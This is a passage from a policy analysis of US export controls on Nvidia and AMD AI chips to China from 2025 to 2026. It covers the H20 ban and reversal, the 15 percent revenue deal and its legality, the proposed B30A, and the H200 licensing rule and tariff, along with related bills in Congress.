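On the day it abandoned the diffusion rule, BIS warned in its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) that anyone who used Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D AI chips, anywhere in the world, risked breaking American law. Huawei, a Chinese company, is Nvidia's main rival in China.

General Prohibition 10 forbids people to buy, use or service a controlled item if they know that someone has broken, or is about to break, US export rules in connection with it. BIS reasoned that Huawei had probably designed its chips with American software, or that the factory had made them with equipment based on American technology, so Huawei would probably have needed a licence to send its designs to the factory, and the factory would probably have needed another to deliver the chips. Without those licences, they had probably broken the rules, so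 BIS presumed a violation and told prospective users to check with their suppliers. It threatened fines, imprisonment and loss of export privileges, but exempted people who obtained a chip only to test what it could do.

This threat is strongest against companies that do business with the US. A Chinese company has less to lose if it sells nothing there and already can't buy the best American chips. The guidance was therefore probably better suited to keeping Huawei out of foreign markets than to reducing its sales in China, where the H20 ban had just removed a competitor.

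### Nvidia's objection

Huang argued on the May call that the ban would hurt the US more than China. He said China would build AI with or without American chips, and called the assumption that it couldn't make its own chips "clearly wrong". He valued the Chinese market at $50 billion and noted that half the world's AI researchers were in China. If those researchers learned to work with Chinese chips, other countries might adopt the chips too. He said that "shielding Chinese chipmakers from US competition" would strengthen them abroad.

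Huang had an obvious commercial interest in making this argument. That doesn't make it wrong, but Nvidia's own figures seem to conflict with part of it. The company had planned for about $8 billion of H20 orders in a single quarter, so Chinese customers evidently didn't think Huawei could supply everything they needed.

Kessler's statement that month gave the administration's general policy but didn't address whether Huawei would replace Nvidia. Feith gave a fuller reply in June 2026. He pointed out that China had come to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls, so it didn't need export controls to make it pursue self-reliance. Huawei was also struggling to produce enough chips, and Feith cited an estimate that it would make only 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the US in 2026. He concluded that relaxing the controls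 "would subsidize" China's efforts rather than prevent them.

The ban's effect on Huawei depends largely on whether the company is short of customers or manufacturing capacity. If it can already sell every chip it makes, banning the H20 doesn't immediately increase its sales, and China ends up with fewer chips. Huang's argument gets stronger over several years, because without Nvidia as a competitor, Huawei can charge more and invest the profits, and developers have more reason to write software for its chips. Whether Huawei can then expand production depends heavily on its access to chipmaking machines, which the H20 ban didn't affect.

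### How the ban does on the four tests

The ban was most successful at denying China compute. It blocked $2.5 billion of H20s in under three weeks and was on course to block about $8 billion more over the following quarter. But it didn't affect the H20s already in China or stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad, and the administration reversed it in July.

The ban probably helped preserve the Western chip advantage in the short run, for the same reason. This is less certain because the Strategy covers who can make chips as well as who has them, and the ban may have helped Huawei's business.

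There is little sign that the ban made chips easier to track. Nvidia hadn't needed licences to sell the earlier H20s, and the April notice didn't require owners to report where those chips were. A ban can also push buyers towards smugglers, who leave no reliable records. Feith cites an estimate that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. That range is wide, and it doesn't show whether the ban increased or reduced smuggling.

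BIS's May guidance, *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), did more for tracking, at least in principle. It listed warning signs for sellers, such as a data centre that couldn't show it had enough power and cooling for the chips it was ordering. It advised sellers to get written assurances about who would use the chips, and recommended visits or independent audits. These measures resemble the Strategy's compute security, but much of the guidance was voluntary, and it relied on sellers to investigate their own customers. It included no provision for chips that report their location.

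The ban was mainly aimed at China, which the Strategy doesn't count as a rogue actor. Group D:5 does include pariah states such as North Korea and Iran, but Nvidia had no market for the H20 outside China, so adding them changed little. The diffusion rule was closer to what the Strategy recommends for rogue actors. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* says the rule was meant to keep advanced AI from "malicious actors" while supplying buyers who accepted security conditions. Nobody knows how well it would have worked, and the burden on allies and American companies might have been too great. But for tracking and rogue actors alone, the loss of that rule in spring 2025 probably mattered more than the H20 ban.

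## The H20 reversal and the 15 percent revenue share

The H20 ban lasted about three months. On 14 July 2025 Nvidia announced on its blog that it was applying to sell the chip in China again and that the US government had assured it "that licenses will be granted". Nvidia still needed licences under the April requirement, but officials now intended to approve them.

Huang had lobbied for this since the spring. Jeff Smith and Bryan Burack of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, write in the Washington Examiner's *Supercharging China's AI capabilities would be a mistake* (2025) that the ban prompted Huang to visit President Trump at Mar-a-Lago, and that he persuaded Trump at the White House in July.

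Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the decision on television the next day, in part by linking the sales to a trade deal on rare-earth magnets, according to Trivium China's *Trump administration explains U-turn on H20 chip sales to China* (2025). Carmakers and arms manufacturers need these magnets, and China makes most of them. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes a similar exchange that month, in which BIS dropped new licence requirements on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing magnets for American firms.

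According to the report, some former officials have pointed out that the US used to reject Chinese attempts to negotiate over such controls. Trading chips for magnets is easier to defend than selling chips for cash, since the US needs magnets for its own weapons. But China can stop licensing magnets whenever it likes, and the US can't easily get the chips back. Phenomenal World reported that China announced sweeping new controls on rare earths in early October.

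### Keeping Chinese developers on American chips

Lutnick's other reason was that the sales would make China dependent on American technology. Rabello (2025) quoted him in Bloomberg Law as wanting Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning American chips and the software that runs on them. He wanted the US to stay one step ahead of what China could build "so they keep buying our chips".

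The argument depends largely on CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. Engineers have to rewrite and retest parts of an AI program written for CUDA before it runs well on a Huawei chip. Few have much reason to do this as long as they can buy Nvidia chips. If Nvidia leaves China, they will have to, which is why Huang warned in May that a ban would strengthen Chinese chipmakers. In July he told reporters that every civil AI model should "run best on the U.S. technology stack".

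This can work only if the chip is good enough that Chinese developers prefer it and weak enough that it doesn't help China much. Lutnick called the H20 Nvidia's "fourth best" chip. Of the four chips compared earlier, it ranks last in processing performance but third in memory bandwidth, ahead of the H100. Trump called it "obsolete" and said China already had the same thing under another name. If that were true, Chinese developers would seem to have little reason to become dependent on the H20.

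Lutnick's version makes more sense, but it commits the US to selling better chips as Huawei improves. This is close to the sliding scale that Sullivan abandoned in 2022, except that Lutnick measured the limit up from the best Chinese technology instead of down from the best American technology.

Smith and Burack doubted that the United States could keep China dependent on its chips. They pointed out that China had spent more than $150 billion on its chip industry since 2014, and that Xi Jinping had ordered officials in 2020 to replace foreign technology. They expected Chinese companies to buy American chips until Huawei caught up and then drop them. They also cited a Commerce Department estimate that Huawei could make only 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. Other estimates were closer to a million, compared with roughly 10 million for Nvidia. Production that low suggests Huawei was limited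 more by manufacturing capacity than by demand, so H20 sales would take little business from it at first.

Huang had some evidence that Nvidia already faced real competition in China. He said its market share there had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent (SiliconANGLE, 2025). But export controls had limited what Nvidia could sell, so the drop doesn't show how well Huawei would compete with Nvidia's best chips.

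Feith objected to measuring success by chip sales. The American "stack" also includes cloud services, AI models and applications, and a Chinese company with more Nvidia chips can compete better in all of those. *Please Do Not Sell B30A Chips to China*, a LessWrong essay from late October, added that customers become more attached to a model than to the chips it runs on. A Chinese company could win customers around the world with a model running on Nvidia chips, then move it to Huawei's without most of them noticing. This seems right about customers, who never touch CUDA, but engineers would still have to port the model. The dependence argument therefore makes a stronger case that chip sales would delay Huawei's software than that they would keep the world on American AI.

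### The AI Action Plan

On 23 July, nine days after Nvidia's announcement, the White House published its AI Action Plan, a list of policies meant to keep the US ahead in AI. The plan calls advanced compute essential for the economy and for new military capabilities, and describes "denying our foreign adversaries access to this resource" as a matter of national security (quoted in Hashim, 2025, *Donald Trump is making Chinese AI great again*).

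Hashim concluded that, by the administration's own account, lifting the H20 ban was a win for China. That follows only if the H20 counts as advanced compute, which officials who called it obsolete or fourth best could dispute. But the government had restricted the chip in April because of its memory and interconnect bandwidth, and neither had changed by July. Hashim also cited a report in *The Economist* that a shortage of chips for inference was the main limit on China's AI industry, and the H20 is good at inference.

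The plan also recommended exploring features that verify where advanced chips are, to make sure they aren't in countries of concern. The Strategy's compute security similarly involves knowing where chips are, including those in China. The Action Plan, however, would use location checks to keep chips out of China. It states the aim of compute denial much more clearly than the Strategy does, so it is the better standard for judging the H20 decision.

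### The August deal

The government began reviewing licence applications in late July, and Huang returned to the White House in August to ask Trump to speed up the process. Trump told reporters on 11 August that when Huang asked for permission to sell the H20, he replied, "I want you to pay us as a country something". By his account, he asked for 20 percent of the sales revenue and they settled on 15. AMD accepted the same terms for its MI308.

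Fifteen percent of revenue is more than it may sound, because it is calculated before subtracting costs. On a chip that sold for $10,000, Nvidia would owe $1,500 even if the chip had cost $9,000 to make.

Some of the BIS staff who handle these licences, including lawyers, learned of the deal from the news, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025). A BIS official told the publication that the licences didn't list the payment as a condition. The White House said that the deal's legality and mechanics were "still being ironed out" (Tom's Hardware). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the deal a "beta test" and asked why the government shouldn't expand it (Fortune, 2025).

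On Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held on 27 August, finance chief Colette Kress said that a few Chinese customers had received licences but that Nvidia had not yet shipped anything under them. She said officials had expressed an "expectation" of 15 percent of revenue but had not published a regulation requiring it.

In November Nvidia repeated this in a quarterly filing, except that the expectation was now "15% or more". By then it had earned about $50 million from the licensed sales, so a 15 percent share would have come to $7.5 million. Nvidia still wrote that it would have to pay if the government issued a regulation, which suggests it hadn't yet paid anything.

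### Whether the charge was legal

The Constitution's Export Clause reads, "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." A court applying it to the deal would have to decide whether the 15 percent was a tax and whether H20s were exported from a state.

The government can charge exporters a user fee for a service, such as the use of a dock, but courts check whether the amount roughly matches the service. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a charge on cargo leaving American ports because it had the features of a tax, even though Congress had labelled it a user fee (Washington Examiner, *Trump administration pay-to-play tactics on AI chip sales to China?*). The 15 percent charge looks even less like a fee for a service. BIS might do much the same work to review a $1 million sale as a $1 billion sale, but the charge would be $150,000 on the first and $150 million on the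 second. Jensen, a law professor at Case Western, told Fortune (2025) that he couldn't see what else to call it but a tax.

The government has a better argument that the H20 isn't a US export, because TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan and Nvidia can ship it to China without bringing it to the US. Dong (2026), in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, thinks the charge is illegal but concedes that some cases limit the Export Clause to goods leaving American soil. The Supreme Court hasn't settled the question. Dong argues that even if the government won on this point, it would still have raised a tax without authorization from Congress, which alone has the power to tax.

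The statutory objection doesn't depend on whether the chips are made in Taiwan or whether the charge is technically a tax. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which BIS issues licences, states that "no fee may be charged in connection with" a licence application.

The government could reply that the payment was a separate agreement, and the BIS official's remark that it wasn't in the licences would support that. But Thea Kendler, who oversaw export licensing under Biden, told Export Compliance Daily that the legal authority was "murky" even for side deals of this kind. Trump himself linked the payment to the licences when he said he wanted the money because he was giving Nvidia a "release" from the restrictions. The words "in connection with" seem broad enough to cover that link, though a court could read them more narrowly. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for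 Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), which examined the later charge on the H200, found no court decision interpreting the fee ban.

It isn't clear that anyone would have sued over the H20. Nvidia and AMD had agreed to pay, and if they sued and won, the government could refuse the licences. Dong suggests other possible plaintiffs, including rival chipmakers, cloud companies that rent computing power to Chinese customers, and American AI companies that compete with the buyers. The Export Control Reform Act shields most BIS decisions from ordinary court review, but Dong argues that judges can still step in when an agency breaks a specific, clear prohibition. A plaintiff would also have had to show that the licences had harmed it, which would have been hard because so few H20s were sold.

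The administration offered little legal argument in public that summer. It mainly said that Nvidia had agreed and that the country deserved a share. When it approved the H200 in December, it collected 25 percent as an import tariff instead, which may mean its own lawyers saw problems with the August deal.

### What the payment does to a security control

Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, argued that if the chips threatened national security, the government should prohibit the sales instead of making money from them. John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chairman, worried about a precedent that would reward the government for granting licences. Liza Tobin, China director on the National Security Council in Trump's first term, accused Trump of selling national security "for corporate profits". A group of security experts and former officials from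 Trump's first term had already called the resumption of sales "a strategic misstep" in a letter to Lutnick.

Charging Nvidia 15 percent of an H20's price doesn't change how fast the chip runs a Chinese model. The charge could still improve security if it reduced sales. But Dong expects Chinese buyers would almost certainly pay the extra, and Nvidia warned investors that it might have to absorb some or all of the cost. In either case, China would get nearly as many chips.

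Trump got to 15 percent by haggling down from 20, and nothing in his account suggests that either number came from an estimate of what the chips would do for China. This weakens the case for defending the payment as compensation. The government allows plenty of exports that carry some risk because the benefits are larger, and charging for them might make sense if the price reflected the harm.

Peter Harrell, a former National Security Council official, warned of "perverse budgetary incentives" for agencies to approve harmful sales to raise money. Hashim calculated that $15 billion of H20 sales would bring in $2.25 billion, well under a tenth of one percent of annual federal spending. It is hard to believe that a government would compromise its security for that amount alone. But a president can announce a payment as a victory, while the harm to security is uncertain and may not show up for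 years.

The precedent probably matters more. Wendy Cutler, a former trade negotiator, wrote that export licences appeared to be "up for sale". White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt said the government might use the approach with other companies (The National, 2025). The US had also spent years persuading Japan and the Netherlands to limit their sales of chipmaking machines to China on security grounds. Their governments might reasonably ask why their companies should give up revenue while the US government takes a share of Nvidia's.

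Officials could have asked Huang for a cap on quantities, regular reports on where the chips were, or independent inspections. He wanted the licences badly enough to give up 15 percent of revenue, so he might have accepted these terms too. Any of them would have done more for compute security than the money did. The public part of the deal was about revenue, but some licences may have had conditions of this kind, since Nvidia told investors that licences could restrict how customers install and use its products.

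### Beijing turns the chips down

At the end of July, before Nvidia could ship any H20s, China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged security flaws in the chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or kill switches.

Whether or not the H20 could be tracked or shut off remotely, Americans had proposed chips that could be. Members of Congress had proposed a law requiring location checks on advanced chips, the Action Plan had just recommended exploring them, and the Strategy proposes chips that switch themselves off in the wrong country. These features would make sales to China easier to monitor, but they also give China a reason not to buy the chips if it fears American control over its data centres.

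Phenomenal World reported that Lutnick's remark about addiction angered Chinese officials, reminding them of the opium trade that Britain forced on China in the nineteenth century, and that they soon told developers not to buy H20s. The same essay describes a later ban on buying any Nvidia chips, but Smith and Burack describe a ban on only the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip. They thought Beijing was keeping open the option of buying more powerful chips that Chinese companies couldn't yet match.

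In September China's antitrust regulator made a preliminary finding that Nvidia had discriminated against Chinese customers by offering them the weaker chips that American law required. Such discrimination would break the terms on which China had approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox. In November Nvidia told investors that it could not make a competitive data-centre chip for China that both governments would approve.

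In August, Kress said that Nvidia could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the quarter to late October if the political problems eased, but on Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) she reported sales of about $50 million. She said large orders "never materialized" because of geopolitical issues and growing competition in China. Nvidia had sold more than 90 times as much in the quarter when the ban began. One customer outside China, where Nvidia had expected no market for the chip, bought about $650 million worth between May and July.

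Beijing's refusal is a problem for both sides of the argument about dependence. Lutnick's plan required Chinese developers to keep buying, but their government could stop them, even though they may well have preferred Nvidia. Critics argued that H20 sales posed no threat to Huawei, but if that was true, Beijing had less reason to block them. Beijing may have agreed with Huang that competition from Nvidia would hold Huawei back. It may also have feared that the chips could be tracked, taken offence, or hoped to get a better offer from the US by waiting.

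### The B30A

On the day he confirmed the 15 percent deal, Trump said he might also allow sales of a weakened Blackwell chip, which would still be better than the H20. He suggested that Nvidia could "take 30% to 50% off of it". Reports soon followed that Nvidia was working on such a chip, the B30A. In August, Kress told investors that the company was still asking the government to approve Blackwell for China.

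*Please Do Not Sell B30A Chips to China* quotes the reported specifications from Saif Khan of IFP. The B30A would have half the processing performance and memory bandwidth of the B300, Nvidia's flagship, for half the price. It would have more than 12 times the processing performance of the H20 and exceed the export limits more than 18 times over. The last two figures are consistent if Khan used the limit of 1,600 for dense chips, since both give a total processing performance of nearly 29,000.

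Halving a chip's speed does little to hold back a buyer who can get two of the slower chips for the price of one faster chip. Khan estimated that a large cluster of B30As would cost only about 20 percent more than an equally powerful cluster of B300s, a difference the Chinese government could easily subsidise. BIS had added performance density to its rules in 2023 to deal with the same problem. If the B30A were half the size of the B300 as well as half as fast, the two chips would have the same performance density.

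Unlike the H20, the B30A would be good at training as well as inference, which made it a much bigger concession. The LessWrong essay had also opposed the H20 sales, but treated them as a far smaller mistake, and warned that enough B30As could let China match the US in compute. Smith and Burack added that chips were scarce. Nvidia had already made or ordered parts for many of its H20s, but every new batch of B30As would use manufacturing capacity that could have gone to chips for American companies.

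The case for the B30A was a stronger version of the case for the H20. China had refused the H20, which its officials considered inferior, so a better chip might win developers back to CUDA. The B30A would also be further ahead of anything Huawei could make. But that was too far ahead by Lutnick's standard of staying one step ahead, since he had said the US wouldn't sell even its third-best chip.

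The dispute peaked in late October, when Trump was about to meet Xi for trade talks and members of Congress feared he would offer the B30A as a concession. The Senate had recently passed the GAIN AI Act as part of its annual defence bill. Its supporters wanted American companies to get advanced chips before Chinese companies did, and Microsoft backed it. Nvidia objected that the act would restrict the president's freedom to change export rules and could let private parties overturn licensing decisions.

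Trump didn't approve the chip. According to Feith, he made clear in November that the most advanced chips, including Blackwells, should not go to China. Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter included no revenue from data-centre computing chips sold there.

### The H20 licences under the four tests

Before April, Nvidia hadn't needed licences to sell the H20 to China. The licences improved tracking because officials now had the names of the approved customers. But officials announced no system for checking where the chips went afterwards, and the 15 percent revenue share didn't fund one.

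The licences also let officials turn away buyers who might pass chips to rogue actors. There is no sign that a terrorist group or small pariah state gained anything from the sales, which totalled only $50 million and so left few chips to pass on.

The West easily kept its chip advantage. Nvidia's total revenue in the quarter to October was $57 billion, more than a thousand times what it earned from the licensed H20s. But the government had been prepared to allow far more H20 sales. If Nvidia had sold $5 billion of H20s every quarter, China would have gained a large amount of inference capacity within a year, and it would have been reasonable to question whether delaying Huawei justified the sales.

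The decision was weakest at denying China compute for a rival superintelligence project. The US stopped withholding the H20, and the remaining limits on Chinese purchases of it came mostly from Beijing. American officials couldn't count on Beijing to keep those limits, especially if China was holding out for a better chip.

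## The December 2025 approval of the H200 and the rule that followed

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced on Truth Social that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China and that the US government would collect a 25 percent charge. He said he had told Xi Jinping and that Xi had "responded positively".

The offer excluded Blackwell chips and the next generation, Rubin, as Boak (2025) reported in *Trump says he’ll allow Nvidia to sell advanced chips to ‘approved customers’*. Trump said the same approach would apply to AMD and Intel. According to Reuters' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025), he didn't say how many chips he would allow or on what conditions. Those details came five weeks later, in a BIS rule and a tariff.

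John Moolenaar, who had criticised the August deal, predicted that China would use the H200 to strengthen its military and would copy Nvidia's technology. The worry about copying is probably weaker, because Chinese engineers already had H20s, which belong to the same Hopper generation, and could study much of the design from those. The bigger change was that the H200 is good at training as well as inference.

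### The comparison with Huawei

Bloomberg's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025) cited an unnamed person familiar with the deliberations, who said officials considered options ranging from selling China no AI chips to letting American companies flood the market and overwhelm Huawei. A Reuters source said officials saw the H200 as a compromise. They feared that a total ban would help Huawei, but Trump had refused to allow Blackwell sales.

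Bloomberg's source also said that Trump thought the H200 carried a lower security risk because Huawei already offered AI systems with comparable performance. In a January press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security, Jeffrey Kessler gave a different justification, that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

The claim about Huawei is stronger for whole systems than for single chips, because a company can make up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910C chips. Nvidia's NVL72, which Trump wouldn't let the company sell to China, links 72 Blackwell chips. In April 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei's system could do about 300,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, compared with about 180,000 trillion for Nvidia's.

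Dividing by 384 gives each Huawei chip about 780 trillion operations a second, roughly four fifths of the H200's speed. Its memory bandwidth is about two thirds of the H200's. These are theoretical peaks, and the practical gap may well be larger because most AI software runs best on Nvidia chips. Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia Shift Hands Xi an Opening on Security Curbs* (2025) put the H200 at least a generation ahead of China's best technology. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, judged Huawei's chips to be significantly behind Nvidia's in performance and manufacturing scale.

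Manufacturing scale matters most for the security argument. On paper, a CloudMatrix 384 matches about 300 H200s, but it uses nearly four times as much electricity as an NVL72. If Huawei made only 200,000 advanced chips in 2025, as the Commerce Department had estimated, it could have built about 520 of these systems, compared with about 2,600 if it made a million chips. However well the system performs, a Chinese company that can't get one would still gain a lot from H200s. The comparison therefore shows that China could build some powerful AI systems without Nvidia, but not that selling it H200s was low-risk, because the risk depends on how much computing power the sales would add.

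### How the January rule works

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. It changed the policy for the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exporters still need a licence, which officials can refuse.

To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is at about three quarters of each limit. AMD's MI325X, the other chip BIS gives as an example, is just under the processing limit. Nvidia's B200 exceeds both limits, and the proposed B30A would have exceeded the processing limit.

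BIS offers case-by-case review only for exports from the US to users in China and Macau. It still presumes denial for shipments from other countries and for Chinese companies' operations abroad. Alibaba could therefore get case-by-case review for a data centre in Hangzhou but not for one in Malaysia, even though American officials could probably inspect the Malaysian one more easily.

The rule also limits a company's exports of a chip to China and Macau to half of what it has shipped to American customers for use in the US. The limit is stated in shipments in the rule's introduction and in total processing performance in the regulation, but the two are equivalent for a single model. If American customers had received a million H200s since the chip went on sale, Nvidia could export up to 500,000. Because the limit counts all past American sales, Nvidia could use several years' worth of allowance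 at once. It couldn't use this route for another chip made only for China, because without American sales the chip would have no allowance.

Nvidia must also certify that the exports won't delay American orders for any of its advanced chips or divert factory capacity from chips for American users. The effect of this requirement depends on how officials interpret it. During a shortage, almost any H200 made for China uses capacity that could have served an American customer, so a strict official could refuse most applications, while a lenient one could accept Nvidia's assurance that it had capacity to spare.

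Before the chips go to China, an independent laboratory headquartered in the US must test them in the US to confirm that they are no more powerful than the exporter told BIS. The laboratory can test a sample from each batch.

The exporter also has to tell BIS how the Chinese buyer will screen its customers and secure its data centre. If the buyer plans to rent out the chips over the internet, BIS asks for a list of users from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and four other places. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. Organisations on the Entity List can't buy the chips or use them remotely.

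Another condition bars buyers that rent out computing power from giving model weights trained on the chips to users the licence application didn't disclose, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would prevent a Chinese cloud company such as Alibaba, which has published the weights of many of its models, from publishing those of a model it trained on H200s. BIS may not have intended that, but the condition makes no exception for public releases.

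### Collecting an export charge as a tariff

Critics had objected that the 15 percent charge on the H20 was an export tax and a licence fee. The H200 charge avoids both objections, at least in form, because Nvidia pays it when the chips enter the US.

The January rule offers case-by-case review only for exports from the US and requires testing there, so Nvidia can't send the chips straight from Taiwan to China. They have to go through the US, where Nvidia pays the tariff and the laboratory tests them.

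Trump imposed the tariff on 14 January under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. His proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), defines the chips by two narrow sets of specifications. The first is a total processing performance between 14,000 and 17,500 with a memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes a second, which fits the H200. The second is a performance between 20,800 and 21,100 with a bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes a second, which fits the MI325X.

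The proclamation exempts chips for large American data centres, startups, research, repairs, public agencies, and consumer and industrial products, so the duty applies mostly to chips that will be re-exported. Customs law often lets importers reclaim a duty after exporting the goods, a refund called drawback. The proclamation rules this out, since Nvidia could otherwise have reclaimed much of the duty.

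White & Case's summary, *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, describes the tariff as applying to chips "not intended for use in the United States". That scope fits poorly with the proclamation's reasoning that the US depends too much on foreign-made chips, because the tariff exempts most of the chips Americans depend on and falls on those that go to China. Khawam notes that critics have questioned whether the tariff is legal, and a court might treat it as an export tax despite its form. The government could reply that section 232 gives the president broad discretion, and that the proclamation presents the tariff as the first phase of a plan to support American chipmaking. The charge now at least had a published legal basis, unlike the August deal.

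### Whether the US could enforce the conditions

American officials can enforce the conditions that apply before a chip leaves the US. They can compare Nvidia's exports with its American sales, check the laboratory's results and refuse a licence. They have much less control over what happens inside China.

Suppose Tencent bought 10,000 H200s for a data centre in China. If Beijing let American inspectors in, they could count the chips, but they would find it much harder to tell whether a company renting some of them was acting for the military, or what programs it had run the month before. They would have to rely largely on Tencent's records, and the Chinese government could tell Tencent not to share them. The US Defense Department has identified Tencent as a "Chinese Military Company". That doesn't prove Tencent would misuse the chips, but it makes the company an awkward choice to screen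 users for military ties.

According to Khawam, Janet Egan and James Sanders of CNAS concluded that the certifications face "significant verification challenges", partly because buyers can redirect chips once they are in China. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argued that the US should sell China no AI chips, because no policy could allow sales while being both enforceable and protective of national security.

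BIS can refuse future licences, which gives a company that hopes to buy more H200s a reason to follow the rules. But this works only if BIS can detect violations and the company still needs Nvidia's chips. BIS says it will routinely check the exporters' certifications by whatever methods it considers appropriate, but the rule doesn't guarantee visits to Chinese data centres.

The rule also omits the Strategy's proposal to require chips to report their location. Location checks could reveal that someone had moved the H200s to another city, but not whether someone was using them for weapons research without moving them. The US could therefore enforce the limits on performance and quantity fairly well and, with better technology, limits on location, but it would probably have to take much of the rest on trust.

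### The GAIN AI Act

Members of Congress had tried to limit chip sales to China before Trump approved the H200. The GAIN AI Act, which Senator Jim Banks introduced, would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before selling to China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) reported in September that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, was urging Senate Republicans to drop it.

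Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) reports that the Senate passed its annual defence bill by 77 votes to 20 in October with the AI chip export act included. The vote was on the whole defence bill, so it doesn't show how many senators would have supported the act by itself.

The House version of the defence bill didn't include the act. *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips* (Nextgov/FCW, 2025) reported that by early December sources didn't expect it in the final version. On 3 December, *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reported that lawmakers had kept it out. Trump announced the H200 decision five days later.

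Opponents thought the act would hurt American chipmakers abroad. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* argued that it would revive key features of the diffusion rule. The January rule partly adopted the act's idea by requiring exporters to certify that American orders would come first. BIS can change that rule without Congress, which alone could have repealed the act.

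### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced a stronger bill in December 2025. His AI OVERWATCH Act would treat AI chips much like weapons. Before BIS could license H200s for China, it would have to give two congressional committees at least 30 days' notice, and Congress could pass a joint resolution to block the sale.

This would probably stop few sales by itself. The president can veto a joint resolution, and Congress needs a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override one. Khawam reports that members have introduced about 300 such resolutions against arms sales under a similar law, and none has blocked a sale. But notice would give critics time to object publicly, and officials might avoid proposing sales that would be hard to defend.

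The bill would require BIS to refuse every licence for stronger chips, including Blackwells. It would also ban some weaker chips first marketed after 1 January 2026, so that Nvidia couldn't design another chip to fall just under the limit. And it would cancel existing licences for chips such as the H200 and freeze new ones until the administration gave Congress a strategy for staying ahead of China in AI.

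The committee approved the bill on 21 January by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present. Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026) names the two opponents as Republicans Rich McCormick and Andy Barr, and reports that a bipartisan agreement had added a two-year ban on Blackwell sales. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026), the bill would also write important security requirements from the January rule into law. So most of the committee wanted to keep the rule's safeguards without leaving the sales entirely to the administration.

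Sacks opposed the bill and replied "Correct" to a social media post that described it as an assault on the president's authority. Around a dozen conservative influencers also attacked it within two days of each other, some in very similar words. Mast accused Nvidia of paying for the campaign, but Khawam found no confirmation that the company was involved.

In July 2026, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), senators prepared to add the bill to the next annual defence bill, with the Blackwell ban shortened to 18 months. They also planned to include the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to track AI chips abroad, and the MATCH Act, which would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China.

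On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed including the chip measures in the defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reported that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them and that Scott's was the last approval needed. The final bill was due within days, but the measures were not yet law.

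### The H200 rule under the four tests

The January rule makes chips easier to track than the H20 deal did. For a licensed H200, BIS knows the buyer and has the exporter's description of the data centre's security, along with a list of the Chinese companies that plan to rent the chip. It has none of this information for a smuggled chip. Huang admitted to senators in December 2026 that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

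Licensing would reduce the number of untracked chips only if buyers switched from smuggled chips to licensed ones. Buyers who want H200s might switch if the tariff and paperwork aren't too much trouble, but there is still no legal way to buy Blackwells for use in China. Without location reporting, the records for licensed chips could also become outdated.

The rule also does fairly well at keeping chips from rogue actors. BIS still presumes denial for sales to North Korea and Iran, and officials can use the list of remote users to spot customers from those countries. A customer using a false identity could still gain remote access if the Chinese company's checks were poor.

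The US would keep the better chips. Reuters reported that Blackwells are about 1.5 times as fast as H200s for training and five times as fast for inference. The volume limit would also stop China from receiving more H200s than American customers, who can buy Blackwells too. But the limit could be high enough to shrink the Western lead, and officials set it as a share of American sales rather than basing it on how much compute would be safe for China to have.

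The decision does worst on compute denial, and better enforcement wouldn't fix that. BIS barred weapons and military uses but not a civilian project to build superintelligence, so a Chinese company could keep every H200 in the declared data centre, screen every customer, refuse all military work, and still use the chips to train a frontier model.

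## How much computing power the sales could give China

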